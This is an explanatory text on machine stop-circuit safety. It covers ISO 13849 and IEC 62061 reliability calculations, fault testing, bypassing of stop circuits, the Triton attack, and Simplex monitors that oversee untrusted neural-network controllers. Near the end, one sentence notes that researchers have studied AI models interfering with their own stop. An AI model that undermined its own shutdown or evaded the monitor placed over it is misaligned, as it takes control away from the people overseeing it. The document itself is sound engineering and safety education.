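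ISO 13849-2 lists faults for each kind of part. In the 2026 draft, the designer may exclude a short between two wires if, for example, the cable is fixed in place and protected from damage, or if the wires run in separate cables. The designer may never exclude a broken wire. The draft also lists no exclusion for a relay or contactor that fails to open. This agrees with what Kleinbreuer and colleagues wrote in 1999, and it is why the conveyor has two contactors.

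The button's two contacts share one red head and one mechanism. If that mechanism broke, pressing the button might open neither contact. For most switches, the draft does not allow designers to exclude such mechanical faults at performance level e, the highest level, so they need a second switch. It makes an exception for emergency stop devices built to the relevant product standard, provided the designer considers a maximum number of operations. Only this exception allows the conveyor to have a single button at each position at level e.

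The feedback loop also depends on the assumption that a mirror contact cannot close while a main contact is still welded. If one did, the safety relay would permit a start with only one working contactor. The draft allows designers to exclude the corresponding fault in relays with mechanically linked contacts, and Hauke and colleagues treat mirror contacts in the same way.

The builder duplicates the contactors, because the builder may not rule out a contactor failing to open, and relies on a single mechanism where the standard allows its failure to be ruled out. The circuit survives any single fault only if the builder was right to rule those failures out.

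A change in manufacturing can undermine an exclusion that used to be sound. Designers may normally exclude a short circuit across certain kinds of resistor. But lead-free soldering and tin finishes can produce tin whiskers, metal needles up to several hundred micrometres long that can bridge two connections. Where the risk of whiskers is high, the draft calls the resistor exclusion "useless". It also allows any exclusion only if the part operates within its specified ratings.

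### Testing with deliberate faults

Validation checks that the finished safety function meets its requirements, including those for its behaviour under faults. ISO has moved the procedure from ISO 13849-2 to the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1. The draft of ISO 13849-2 now mainly lists safety principles, well-tried parts and faults. These lists are not complete, and designers who depart from them must justify and document their decision.

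To test the circuit, the engineer has to create the fault on purpose and observe both the stop and the attempted restart. Pressing the button is not enough, because if Q1 has welded, the second contactor still stops the belt and the circuit passes the test. The Therac-20's interlocks similarly hid the error in its program.

Hauke and colleagues show how this works on a paper-cutting guillotine that runs only while the operator holds down two buttons. The engineers first work out on paper what should happen if a fault occurs, such as a relay no longer switching or one of the buttons responding late. They then introduce such faults into a prototype. The test record lists the expected safe response to each fault and whether the guillotine passed.

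On the conveyor, an engineer could power the coil of Q1 from a separate supply so that Q1 stays closed, and then press the emergency stop. The belt must then stop, and the start button must have no effect afterwards. The engineer would repeat the test with Q2, disconnect each button loop in turn, and join the two loops together. Another test would hold the controller's output on during an emergency stop.

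The exclusions need checking too, though mostly by inspection. If the design excludes a short between two wires because they run in protected ducts, somebody has to confirm that the electrician ran them there. The engineer also has to confirm that the contactors have mirror contacts, since an ordinary auxiliary contact would pass most of the same tests.

### Unpressed buttons, bypasses and shared causes

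The circuit stops the machine only after someone presses the button, so it would not have helped on the escalator near Boston, where the riders did not press one. The builder therefore also needs guards or sensors that trigger the stop without a human decision, such as a switch on a guard door or a light curtain in front of the roller.

Adding triggers can weaken the monitoring, however. Siemens allows several emergency stop buttons in series even at the highest level, because it assumes people press only one at a time. It does not allow door switches in series at that level. If two doors share the loops and one has a faulty switch, opening and closing the other door can make the signals look normal again and hide the fault.

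Staff can also defeat the circuit on purpose. If an electrician bridges one of the button's two contacts, the next press opens only one loop, and a safety relay that compares the two can detect the difference. If the electrician bridges both, pressing the button opens neither loop, so the relay detects neither the press nor the bridging.

Bridging the feedback loop is perhaps more tempting. If Q1 welds during a busy shift, the safety relay blocks every start. Bridging the loop gets the line going again, and the emergency stop still works because Q2 still opens. But the relay can no longer detect a welded contactor, so if Q2 also welds, nobody will find out until they need the stop.

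Designers can make some bypasses harder. Hauke and colleagues suggest mounting a door sensor where people cannot easily reach it. Siemens sells door switches that respond only to a coded counterpart, sometimes one individually matched to the switch. Neither measure prevents an electrician with access to the control cabinet from adding a wire.

Finally, one cause may disable both channels. Q1 and Q2 are in series, so the same motor current flows through both, and a severe short circuit could weld the contacts of both shut at once. A fuse reduces this risk by limiting the current. The ISO draft also recommends that the two contactors not switch at the same moment. If Q1 always closes last and opens first, all the arcing occurs in Q1. Q2 switches without load, so it is still in good condition when Q1 fails.

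Other shared causes, such as overheating or a defective batch, are unrelated to the motor current. Using two different kinds of device, as in the circuit with a contactor and a circuit-breaker, helps against a common defect, but the same heat may still affect both. For categories 3 and 4, EN 954-1 required designers to take such faults into account. According to Kleinbreuer and colleagues, it otherwise barely mentioned systematic faults, and it gave designers no figure for how often a shared cause might still make both channels fail.

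## How the standards calculate the reliability of a stop, from 2005

The categories of EN 954-1 describe how a stop circuit behaves after a fault, but not how often faults occur. Suppose two conveyors have identical pairs of monitored contactors, and one starts 300 times a day while the other starts five times. The contactors on the busy conveyor wear sixty times as fast, yet both circuits belong in the same category. A builder could use two unreliable channels and still meet Category 3, because the stop would still work after any single fault.

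Hauke and colleagues trace the remedy to IEC 61508, a series of basic standards for electronic and programmable safety systems that accounts for how likely each component is to fail. Two standards for machines then adopted the idea.

### Two standards and one scale

IEC published the first edition of IEC 62061 in 2005 as the machine industry's version of IEC 61508. In 2006, ISO revised ISO 13849-1 to add failure rates to the categories. IEC 62061 gives designers more freedom in how they structure a circuit, but at first it covered only electrical and electronic systems. IEC extended it to other technologies in 2021.

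In 2011, IEC proposed merging the two standards because they overlap so much. According to Hauke and colleagues, the ISO committee abandoned the project in October 2015 after long disputes among the experts. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, 90 per cent of 715 respondents used ISO 13849-1.

Both standards grade a safety function by its average frequency of dangerous failure per hour, abbreviated PFH after an older name, "probability of a dangerous failure per hour". A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to work when needed. A contactor that will not open is a dangerous failure, but a broken coil wire is not, because it stops the belt.

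*Machine safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists the performance levels and safety integrity levels side by side. The last column converts the hourly rates into years.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Safety integrity level | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 1 to 11 years |
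| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The long times are averages over many machines. If a factory group runs a thousand conveyors whose stops each fail once in 1,140 years, it should expect nearly one failed stop a year.

The grade applies to the whole function, from trigger to final element. The designer calculates a failure rate for each part and adds the rates together, so one unreliable part can lower the grade. The scale is meant for functions that are needed at least once a year. It doesn't cover an emergency stop that nobody presses for a decade, although the guards and door switches on the same machine may be used far more than once a year.

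### From rated cycles to a failure rate

Contactors and switches wear out with use, so their makers state reliability in operating cycles. The usual figure is B10D, the number of cycles after which ten per cent of a sample have failed dangerously. The designer combines it with n, the number of cycles per year on the machine in question, to obtain the mean time to dangerous failure, or MTTFD:

MTTFD = B10D ÷ (0.1 × n)

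The factor is 0.1 because a tenth of the parts have failed by the time they reach B10D cycles, and the average time to failure is about ten times that long.

Lundteigen uses a contactor with a B10D of two million cycles. On the conveyor that starts 300 times a day, it would make 109,500 cycles a year, and its mean time to dangerous failure would be 183 years. The failure rate, λ, is the reciprocal of that time, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

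The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but real contactors fail more often as they wear, so nobody expects this one to last 183 years. In a technical report from March 2026, ISO therefore accepts the constant rate only up to the B10D point. The conveyor's contactor would reach that point, two million cycles, after about 18 years, and the owner would then have to replace it, even if the rest of the stop is meant to last 20 years.

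ISO also considers the formula inappropriate for parts that operate less than about once a month, because wear is then no longer the main cause of failure. Even for a contactor that operates once a day, Lundteigen calculates a mean time to dangerous failure of 54,795 years. Over that time, corrosion or dust would presumably matter much more than the number of cycles.

A channel usually contains several parts in a row, and it fails if any one of them does. To find the channel's mean time to dangerous failure, the designer adds the parts' failure rates and takes the reciprocal of the sum. In another of Lundteigen's examples, a guard door opens every minute for sixteen hours a day. The mean time to dangerous failure is 571 years for the door switch and 57 for the contactor. The channel's is therefore 52 years, and a better switch would hardly help.

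ISO limits how much reliable parts can raise the calculated reliability of a stop. A channel's mean time to dangerous failure counts as at most 100 years in categories B to 3 and at most 2,500 years in Category 4, even if the calculation gives a higher figure. These limits are meant to make redundancy and testing necessary at the higher performance levels. Without them, a single contactor with a long calculated life could be the only protection on a very dangerous machine.

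IEC 62061 serves the same aim by directly limiting the SIL that a structure can reach, based on the share of a component's failures that are harmless or detected. In Lundteigen's example this share is 85 per cent for the contactor, which limits a single contactor to SIL 1 and a pair to SIL 2, however low their calculated failure rates are.

### Diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage, or DC, is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. In terms of failure rates it is

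DC = λDD ÷ λD

where λD is the rate of all dangerous failures and λDD the rate of those that the system detects. If a contactor would fail dangerously ten times in a thousand years and the monitoring would detect nine of those failures, its coverage is 90 per cent. ISO 13849-1 calls coverage low from 60 per cent, medium from 90 and high from 99. Anything below 60 counts as none.

Designers usually estimate this share rather than measure it. According to Hauke and colleagues, designers list the tests that monitor each part of the circuit and look up a typical coverage for each test in a table in the standard. They then average the values across the channel, giving more weight to parts that fail more often. In Lundteigen's door example, the switch has 60 per cent coverage and the contactor has 75 per cent. The contactor fails ten times as often, so the weighted average is about 74 per cent.

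ISO counts diagnostics as effective only if the system responds to a detected fault with the safe action the designer specified, such as preventing the next start.

With the category, the mean time to dangerous failure and the coverage, a designer can look up the performance level without any further calculation. Lundteigen gives the simplified table:

| Mean time to dangerous failure of each channel | Cat. B, no coverage | Cat. 1, no coverage | Cat. 2, low | Cat. 2, medium | Cat. 3, low | Cat. 3, medium | Cat. 4, high |
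|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 years | a | – | a | b | b | c | – |
| 10 to 30 years | b | – | b | c | c | d | – |
| 30 to 100 years | – | c | c | d | d | d | e |

Structure and part quality can partly compensate for each other. A designer can reach level c with one channel of very dependable parts, or with two monitored channels of fairly poor ones. This table lists level e only under Category 4, but a more detailed chart in the standard also lists it for some Category 3 designs with good parts.

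### The common cause checklist

The remaining quantity is the share of a channel's dangerous failures whose cause also disables the other channel. The standards call this the common cause factor, β. If β is 2 per cent, one in fifty of a channel's dangerous failures has a cause that disables both channels.

Such events are rare, and few machine builders have the records to calculate β. ISO 13849-1 therefore uses a checklist. The designer collects points for measures such as keeping the channels apart, using different technologies in each, and protecting both from electrical disturbance. Hauke and colleagues count eight typical measures with a total of 100 points, and a design in Category 2, 3 or 4 needs at least 65. Category 2 has only one working channel, but it is included because a shared cause could disable both that channel and the equipment that tests it.

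The table of failure frequencies in ISO 13849-1 assumes a β of 2 per cent, so a design that barely passes the standard's checklist gets the same value as one with full marks. IEC 62061 also has a checklist, but designers use their score on it to estimate β.

### Two identical monitored channels

The first edition of IEC 62061 combines these quantities in a formula for two identical channels with diagnostics. In a slightly simplified form it is

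PFH = (1 − β)² × λ² × [DC × T₂ + (1 − DC) × T₁] + β × λ

Here λ is the dangerous failure rate of one channel, T₂ is the time between automatic tests, and T₁ is the life of the system or the time between full manual inspections, whichever is shorter.

The first part of the formula covers independent failures, in which the second channel fails before anybody has repaired the first. If the automatic test can detect the first failure, it does so after half a test interval on average, so the second channel has only that long to fail. If the test can't detect it, the fault remains until the end of the system's life, which is half of that life on average. Either channel may fail first, which doubles both times and cancels the factors of one half. The second part, β × λ, covers shared causes, which make both channels fail at once, so it includes no waiting time.

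Suppose each channel has a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one in 114 years. Coverage is 90 per cent, the system lasts 20 years (175,200 hours), and a test takes place every 8 hours, as on a conveyor that checks its contactors at the start of each shift. The expression in square brackets is then

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 175,200 = 17,527 hours

With β at 2 per cent, independent failures contribute 0.98² × 10⁻¹² × 17,527, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Shared causes contribute 0.02 × 10⁻⁶, or 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The total is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 3,100 years, which is in the SIL 3 band.

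If β is 10 per cent instead and the individual channels are unchanged, independent failures fall slightly to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, but failures from shared causes rise to 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, or one failure in about 1,000 years. This is just outside the SIL 3 band, so any stop function that contains this pair can reach SIL 2 at best.

The designer might try to recover SIL 3 with better monitoring. The table gives the result of some changes to the same pair.

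| Coverage | β | Independent failures per hour | Shared causes per hour | Total per hour | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 90% | 2% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| 99% | 2% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 99% | 10% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |

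Without monitoring, most of the risk comes from the two channels failing independently. Monitoring removes most of this risk, and failures with a shared cause then limit how reliable the pair can be. At a β of 10 per cent, the pair does not reach SIL 3 even with 99 per cent coverage. Testing every hour instead of every eight makes almost no difference, because most of the independent risk comes from faults that the test cannot detect. A third identical channel would not help much either if the same heat or short circuit disables all three.

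In Lundteigen's door example, two contactors with a β of 10 per cent together fail dangerously 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, and shared causes account for 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ of that. The door switch in front of them has no duplicate and adds 8.0 × 10⁻⁸, more than the contactor pair. Shared causes limit reliability only where the designer has duplicated the parts, and a single fault elsewhere in the chain can still be the main risk.

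The result also depends on the formula. Lundteigen's simplified version leaves out detected failures, on the assumption that the machine stops safely whenever it detects one. For the pair in the worked example, it gives about a tenth of the rates above, which would allow SIL 3 at either value of β. The assumption is reasonable when one contactor welds and the other can still open, but it is wrong when a short circuit welds both, because the machine can't stop safely even though the monitoring detects the fault. For cases without a safe reaction, Lundteigen says to use the full dangerous failure rate. Using that rate for the whole pair gives the result in the first row of the table, about fifty times the simplified one.

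ISO's 2026 report says the methods in the two standards usually give somewhat different values. It finds that IEC 62061's equations can be very conservative for two tested channels, and calls ISO 13849-1's table inflexible because it fixes β and the 20-year life. The report offers a third set of formulas, based on models that follow a system through its working, faulty and repaired states.

IEC has also changed its calculations since 2005. The 2021 edition put the methods in a new annex, and in 2024 IEC corrected two examples in which the formula for the test interval was upside down. The consolidated text from IEC (2026) includes a further amendment, so a designer should take the formula for a real machine from that text.

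### The Chalmers emergency stop

Wen and Tan (2026), in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, applied the ISO method to a stop they built. Their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, written with support from Volvo Group, is about driverless vehicles on closed sites such as ports and mines.

The engineers' stop has two channels, each with its own processor and program, and both read the contacts of a red button. Channel A runs on a ready-made processor core, and Channel B runs on a processor that the engineers assembled on the same chip from programmable logic, which is circuitry with configurable connections.

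Every five milliseconds the channels exchange a short message with their current state, a counter and a checksum. If they disagree for 30 milliseconds, they go into an error state that lasts until somebody resets them by hand. Each channel also keeps two copies of its important variables and compares them every millisecond, checks its stored program for changes, and tests its own processor.

Wen and Tan estimate that comparing the channels detects 99 per cent of faults in the inputs and outputs. For faults in the logic, they estimate 90 per cent coverage in channel A and 80 per cent in channel B, where the processor test is less thorough. The average coverage is 96 per cent for channel A and 93 per cent for channel B, both of which are classed as medium.

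These averages give input, logic and output equal weight, but ISO's formula weights each part by its failure rate. If most dangerous failures occurred in the logic, channel B's coverage would be closer to 80 per cent, which the standard classes as low. The performance level would still be d, because the simplified table gives d for Category 3 with either low or medium coverage when the parts are highly reliable.

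The percentages come from the standard's table. Wen and Tan also tested the diagnostics by disconnecting inputs and injecting faults through software, and the channels responded correctly each time. However, many of the software commands set the fault flag directly. Those tests confirm that the stop reacts to a reported fault, but not that the diagnostics would detect a real one.

For the hardware they calculated mean times to dangerous failure of 1,863 years for the programmable logic and 116,962 years for the other processor. ISO's cap reduces both to 100. Their common cause score is 80:

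| Measure | Points | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | 15 | separate processors and a controlled link between them |
| Diversity | 20 | different processors, memory and software |
| Protection against electrical and thermal stress | 15 | monitoring of operating conditions on the chip |
| Analysis of shared causes | 5 | the engineers' own assessment |
| Protection against electromagnetic interference | 25 | measures intended for the finished vehicle, without tests |

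Without the 25 points for electromagnetic interference, the score would be 55 and the design would fail. Wen and Tan say they did not test the prototype for this interference and based the points on what a finished vehicle would have. The points for separation are also debatable, since a fault in the chip's power supply could affect both processors. Wen and Tan note that comparing the channels cannot detect a disturbance that changes both in the same way.

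They conclude that the design reaches Category 3 and performance level d. The standard's more detailed chart suggests it might reach e, but they keep to d because the prototype lacks a complete output stage. The prototype only switches indicator lamps, and nothing combines the two channels' outputs into one stop command or reads the outputs back. The rating therefore covers the logic of a stop but not the final element that would halt a vehicle.

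### Failures without a rate

None of these calculations includes systematic failures. ISO's 2026 report lists this exclusion among its basic assumptions and refers designers to the other requirements of ISO 13849-1.

This is because programming errors don't occur at random. For the conveyor whose slow mode skips the line of code that checks the stop button, the failure rate would depend entirely on how often workers use that mode. Nobody can estimate such a rate for an error that nobody has found.

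The standards instead regulate how people design the system. Lundteigen writes that IEC 62061 covers software subjects including development steps, programming tools, modular design, testing, documentation and the control of changes. Under the 2021 edition, the company also needs a plan for managing functional safety, and the people who check the software must have some independence from those who wrote it. ISO added similar material to ISO 13849-1 in 2023, with new annexes on avoiding software errors and on electromagnetic interference. Hauke and colleagues explain that the measures become stricter as the required performance level rises.

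For the slow mode, such a process might start with a specification that the stop button must work in every operating mode. A reviewer would compare the program with that requirement, a tester would press the button in each mode, and after every later change somebody would repeat the tests that the change could affect. These steps would give the company several chances to find the missing line, but they would not give it a probability that every check misses the line.

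Diversity is the other defence. If different people write the programs for two channels on different processors, they are less likely to make the same coding mistake. Diversity helps less against a mistake in the specification. Wen and Tan's channels differ in processor, memory and software, but both use the same rules for moving between four states: starting, running, stopped and error. If those rules were wrong, both channels would go wrong in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the fault.

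IEC 62061 does not use the fourth safety integrity level (SIL) in IEC 61508, which is for failure rates below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Lundteigen thinks a likely reason is that machines need too much human interaction for anyone to make systematic failures rare enough for that level to be meaningful. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to SIL 3. A calculated rate of 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour describes the contactors and relays well enough, but the stop is only that reliable if its design contains no serious error. The rate also excludes deliberate tampering.

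### How much rests on judgement

The calculation looks more exact than its inputs are. An engineer decides whether two channels are separate enough to earn 15 points, and another engineer might disagree. The coverage of a test comes from a table of typical values, and β is assumed to be 2 per cent for every design that passes the checklist. In the worked example, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 2 is at a β of about 8.5 per cent, and no checklist is precise enough to distinguish 8 per cent from 9.

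The standards accept that these are estimates. IEC describes its method for common causes as "a simple qualitative approach". ISO attributes the differences between methods to their modelling and to unavoidable simplifications. Its 2026 formulas let designers with better information use a β other than 2 per cent.

The standards also require more than a low calculated failure rate. In ISO 13849-1, a single untested channel cannot reach level d or e whatever its calculated failure rate, and a design that meets its target rate must still satisfy the requirements for its category and its software. Several simplifications in the calculations err on the side of safety. For example, ISO's formulas don't count it in a design's favor when a failure happens to stop the machine.

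This is a good answer to the objection that a designer could use the calculation to give a bad circuit a good grade. It is less convincing for β, because failures from shared causes make up most of the calculated failure rate in a well-monitored pair, and the structural requirements do not correct a β that is too optimistic.

The cap of 100 years provides some margin. If each channel actually fails only once in 1,000 years, β could be as high as 20 per cent before shared failures became more frequent than the calculation assumes. Electronic channels like those at Chalmers may well have that much margin. The contactors on the busy conveyor, at 183 years, have much less, and a β of 3.7 per cent would eliminate it.

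## Keeping stops independent of complex software, from 1998

An engineer can list the faults of two contactors and a safety relay and estimate how often most of them occur, but nobody can do this for the packing program that runs the conveyor, which may have thousands of lines and change every month. The hard-wired circuit avoids the problem by keeping the program out of the stop. Keeping the two separate has become harder since the late 1990s because builders have put safety programs and ordinary programs on the same controller, attackers have reached safety controllers over networks, and neural networks now control some machines.

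### One controller for both programs

Suppose the conveyor's builder wants to replace the safety relay with a few lines of code in the controller that already runs the belt. This would save a device and its wiring, and the operator's screen could show which button somebody pressed. But the stop would then run on the same processor as the packing program.

IEC 61508, the basic standard that both machine standards draw on, allows this under a condition that already appeared in a draft of its software part, IEC (1997). If software performs both safety functions and ordinary ones, all of it counts as safety-related unless its designers show that the two are adequately independent. If it performs safety functions of different integrity levels, all of it has to meet the highest level unless they show the same for those functions.

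Under this default, the builder has a strong reason to demonstrate independence, because otherwise every change to the packing program, even a new label format, has to go through the reviews and tests for safety software. The draft also calls for keeping the safety-related part as small as practicable. Cost is one reason for this. Another, according to VTT, Finland's technical research centre, is that large programs have a higher density of defects than small ones.

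Engineers call the required demonstration "freedom from interference", and it has to cover every way one program could disturb another. Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems*, an article about the car industry's version of the standard, describes several. A program can corrupt data that another program uses, leave that program waiting forever, or flood it with messages. On the conveyor, the packing program might write a parcel count to the wrong place in memory and overwrite the state of the stop button. It might also get stuck in an endless loop, so that the processor never reads the button.

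A memory partition prevents the stray write. Hardware in the processor assigns each program its own area of memory and blocks it from writing anywhere else. A time partition prevents the endless loop from taking over the processor. If the controller works in ten-millisecond cycles, its operating system might reserve three milliseconds of each cycle for the safety program. It interrupts the packing program after seven milliseconds, whether or not that program has finished. The designer has to show that the safety program always finishes within its three milliseconds.

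Data should also flow in one direction where possible. The packing program has to be told about an emergency stop, so the safety program sends it a message. The safety program accepts data from the packing program only if it can check that data first. IEC (2010), the revised edition of the software part, has an annex on techniques for preventing interference on a single computer.

With these partitions, the packing program can have almost any error without disabling the stop. But the operating system that enforces the partitions becomes part of the stop function and has to meet the same requirements. The two programs also share a chip and a power supply. The partitions don't help if the processor fails, so safety controllers for the higher levels usually have a second processor.

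Somebody has to judge whether the argument for a design's freedom from interference is sound. The 61508 Association (2023), a British industry group, tells assessors to look for a justified division between safety and ordinary software, evidence that the parts do not interfere, and an analysis of common causes of failure. In a discussion among safety engineers, *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, Ladkin (2013) agreed that the standard requires an analysis of this kind but asked "how is it established that it is done well?"

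The default rule partly answers this concern, because an unconvincing argument costs the builder money without reducing the workers' protection. But the rule works only if an assessor notices that the argument is unconvincing. An error in the partitioning may cause no trouble for years, as happened with the fault in the Therac-20's program.

### Separate shutdown systems in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants follow IEC 61511, which applies the principles of IEC 61508 to the process industry. A plant's control system keeps temperatures and pressures near their targets, and its shutdown system closes valves or cuts off heating when a measurement passes a limit. IEC 61511 recommends keeping the two systems separate, from the sensors through the logic to the valves.

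The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) gives several reasons for keeping the shutdown system separate from the control system. Separation reduces the number of failures that affect both systems, and makes the shutdown system easier to validate and to protect from unauthorised access. Engineers change the control system far more often than the shutdown system, and separation lets them do so without reassessing the shutdown system each time. It also reduces the analysis needed, as Black had already pointed out for machines with guards.

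Plants nevertheless share more equipment between the two systems than they used to. The association distinguishes four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What control and shutdown share | How independence is shown |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | nothing; networks and workstations are separate, and often the suppliers too | largely self-evident |
| Interfaced | a simple data link between the two controllers | largely self-evident |
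| Integrated | a network and sometimes the engineers' workstation, but not the controllers | firewalls, access protection and separate procedures |
| Common | the controller, and possibly its processor | separation inside the controller, plus further technical and organisational measures |

Supporters of integration have a reasonable case. Two systems bought from different suppliers may contain the same chip, yet people tend to assume they share no weaknesses. A single supplier can address shared causes of failure explicitly, by building different hardware and software into the two parts and having an outside body certify the result. The association also credits integration with better diagnostics.

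But integration can also leave one team designing, modifying and maintaining both the control and shutdown systems, so one person's misunderstanding can affect both. The association recommends separate teams, documents and test procedures to prevent this. It also warns that integration increases cyber risk, since a shared controller puts control and shutdown in the same security zone. In 2017 it still counted few systems with a shared controller but described integrated systems as increasingly prevalent.

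For accidental faults, a careful analysis of shared causes seems better evidence of independence than the use of two different brands. The analysis is less reassuring against a deliberate attack. The association dated its guidance 18 December 2017, four days after the security company FireEye described an attack on a shutdown system.

### The Triton attack

In August 2017, the shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia halted part of the plant for no apparent reason. Investigators found malware designed for the plant's safety controllers, a Schneider Electric model called Triconex. FireEye named the malware Triton. It was the first publicly known malware built to attack a system that protects people from industrial accidents.

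The intruders had reached the safety controllers over the plant's network and were trying to gain the ability to reprogram them, but nobody was hurt. A Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and compare their results. According to FireEye, a check between the processors failed during the attack, so the controllers went into their safe state, which stopped the process.

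The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but staff had left it in the position that allows changes. Software can't turn such a key, so the switch could have protected the controllers even after the intruders reached the network.

In 2022 US prosecutors published charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. The charges described two emergency shutdowns at the plant in 2017. The first did not lead anyone to the malware. As with the blown fuses in Chicago, the protection reacted to a problem before anyone understood it.

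Triton shows that a fail-safe design can help even against a threat its designers may not have considered. But the plant was also lucky, since the attack was discovered because it disturbed the controllers. Changes that passed every check might have stayed in place until the plant needed the shutdown system.

### Why failure rates do not cover an attacker

Suppose a plant's control system lets the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails to respond to one such event in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, an unprotected event should occur once in 10,000 years. But an attacker with access to both systems can disable the shutdown system and then raise the pressure, so the 10,000-year figure can't be used to estimate how soon an attack might happen.

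Several assumptions behind the reliability calculations fail when someone attacks the system. Designers normally do not have to consider two unrelated faults occurring at once, but an attacker can cause both deliberately. Extra channels help against wear, but if all three processors load their program from the same source, altering that program affects all three. Diagnostics compare a system with its expected behaviour, which an attacker can try to imitate.

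An attacker's action is more like a systematic failure. The conveyor's faulty slow mode does harm only when somebody happens to use it at the wrong time, but an attacker who knows about the fault can choose that time. An attacker may also look for a way around a safeguard that engineers add, whereas an ordinary programming error doesn't adapt.

Using two different systems still has some value, because an attacker may have to find a weakness in each. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, cites operating experience from nuclear plants in which the main concern about shared-cause failures is software faults common to every identical copy. The established defence there is to use different designs, but this protects much less if the same workstation and password can change both systems.

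To protect a stop against an attacker, the designer therefore has to ask who can reach it and what they can change, rather than how often its parts fail. Somebody who takes over the conveyor's controller through the company network still cannot close the safety relay's contacts, because the stop circuit is hard-wired. They would have to go to the control cabinet to bypass it.

Under the standards, designers should consider security, although they cannot give it a failure rate. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors lists protection from "malevolent or unauthorised action" among the requirements that a software specification must state. The association's guidance on shutdown systems refers engineers to IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, for detailed measures.

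### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will make protection against tampering an explicit duty of machine makers when it replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Makers will have to protect software and data that matter for safety, and the hardware that gives access to them, against accidental or intentional corruption. Connecting another device, on site or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation.

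The machine also has to identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence when somebody changes it. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, the control system has to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to cause a hazardous situation.

On the conveyor, this might mean the safety controller accepts a new program only from an authorised person and records the change. A pair of contactors with a hard-wired button would leave much less software to protect. But the regulation does not require that design, so a maker can still use a shared controller with suitable safeguards.

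Its wording on attacks is about third parties, such as an outsider who breaks into the network. It does not clearly cover a controller that interferes with its own stop, a behavior that researchers have studied in AI models.

### An untrusted controller with a trusted one behind it

The control program has also become harder to check. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusts during training on examples. It may drive a vehicle better than hand-written rules, but engineers cannot review millions of numbers the way they review lines of code.

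The Simplex design lets engineers use such a controller without trusting it. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed it with colleagues in the 1990s, and *GURU* credits the pattern to a 2001 paper of his. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers and update running systems safely.

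The design has an untrusted controller, a simpler trusted one, and a monitor that switches between them. The untrusted controller normally runs the machine. When the machine approaches a dangerous state, the monitor hands control to the trusted controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the trusted controller doesn't need to do everything the untrusted one can. It might only stop a vehicle, for example.

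Nesti and colleagues built such a system for a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pole upright. Cutting the power would let the pole fall, so the trusted controller has to keep balancing it. It can do this only if the pole isn't already tilting too far or moving too fast.

The engineers therefore calculate the region of states from which the trusted controller can still recover, and the monitor has to switch to that controller before the pole leaves the region. Their method always gives a region inside the true one, so an error makes the monitor switch too early rather than too late. Another method calculates where the system could go next from its current state, but this can take too much computing power for a fast machine.

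The other machine in the experiments was a small wheeled robot. Such equations are hard to write for it, so its monitor uses fixed limits, which can apply to speed, position or distance from obstacles. In the experiments, the fallback could handle unsafe behaviour by the neural network on both machines.

Everything runs on a single chip. A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into several virtual ones, keeps two domains apart. The neural network runs under Linux in the untrusted domain. The trusted domain contains the monitor and the simple controller and handles the sensors and motors, so the network's commands reach the motors only through that domain.

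The hypervisor also divides the processor's fast memory between the domains and reserves a share of the traffic to main memory for each. Otherwise the neural network could slow down the monitor without writing anything to the monitor's memory. Nesti and colleagues chose this arrangement because a small robot may not have the space, power or weight allowance for separate computers. The monitor's independence depends on freedom from interference, as it does for two programs on a conveyor's controller.

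Unlike an emergency stop, this design does not need to be reset by hand. The monitor returns control to the neural network as soon as its checks show that this is safe, which is convenient for a robot on a long journey. But switching back and forth can itself make the machine unstable, and possibly nobody will investigate why the monitor took over.

### Checking commands against limits

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has described a related design that pairs a "doer" with an independent "checker". The doer works out what the machine should do, and the checker tests whether the result stays within safe limits. If it doesn't, or if the checker stops responding, the machine goes to its safe state.

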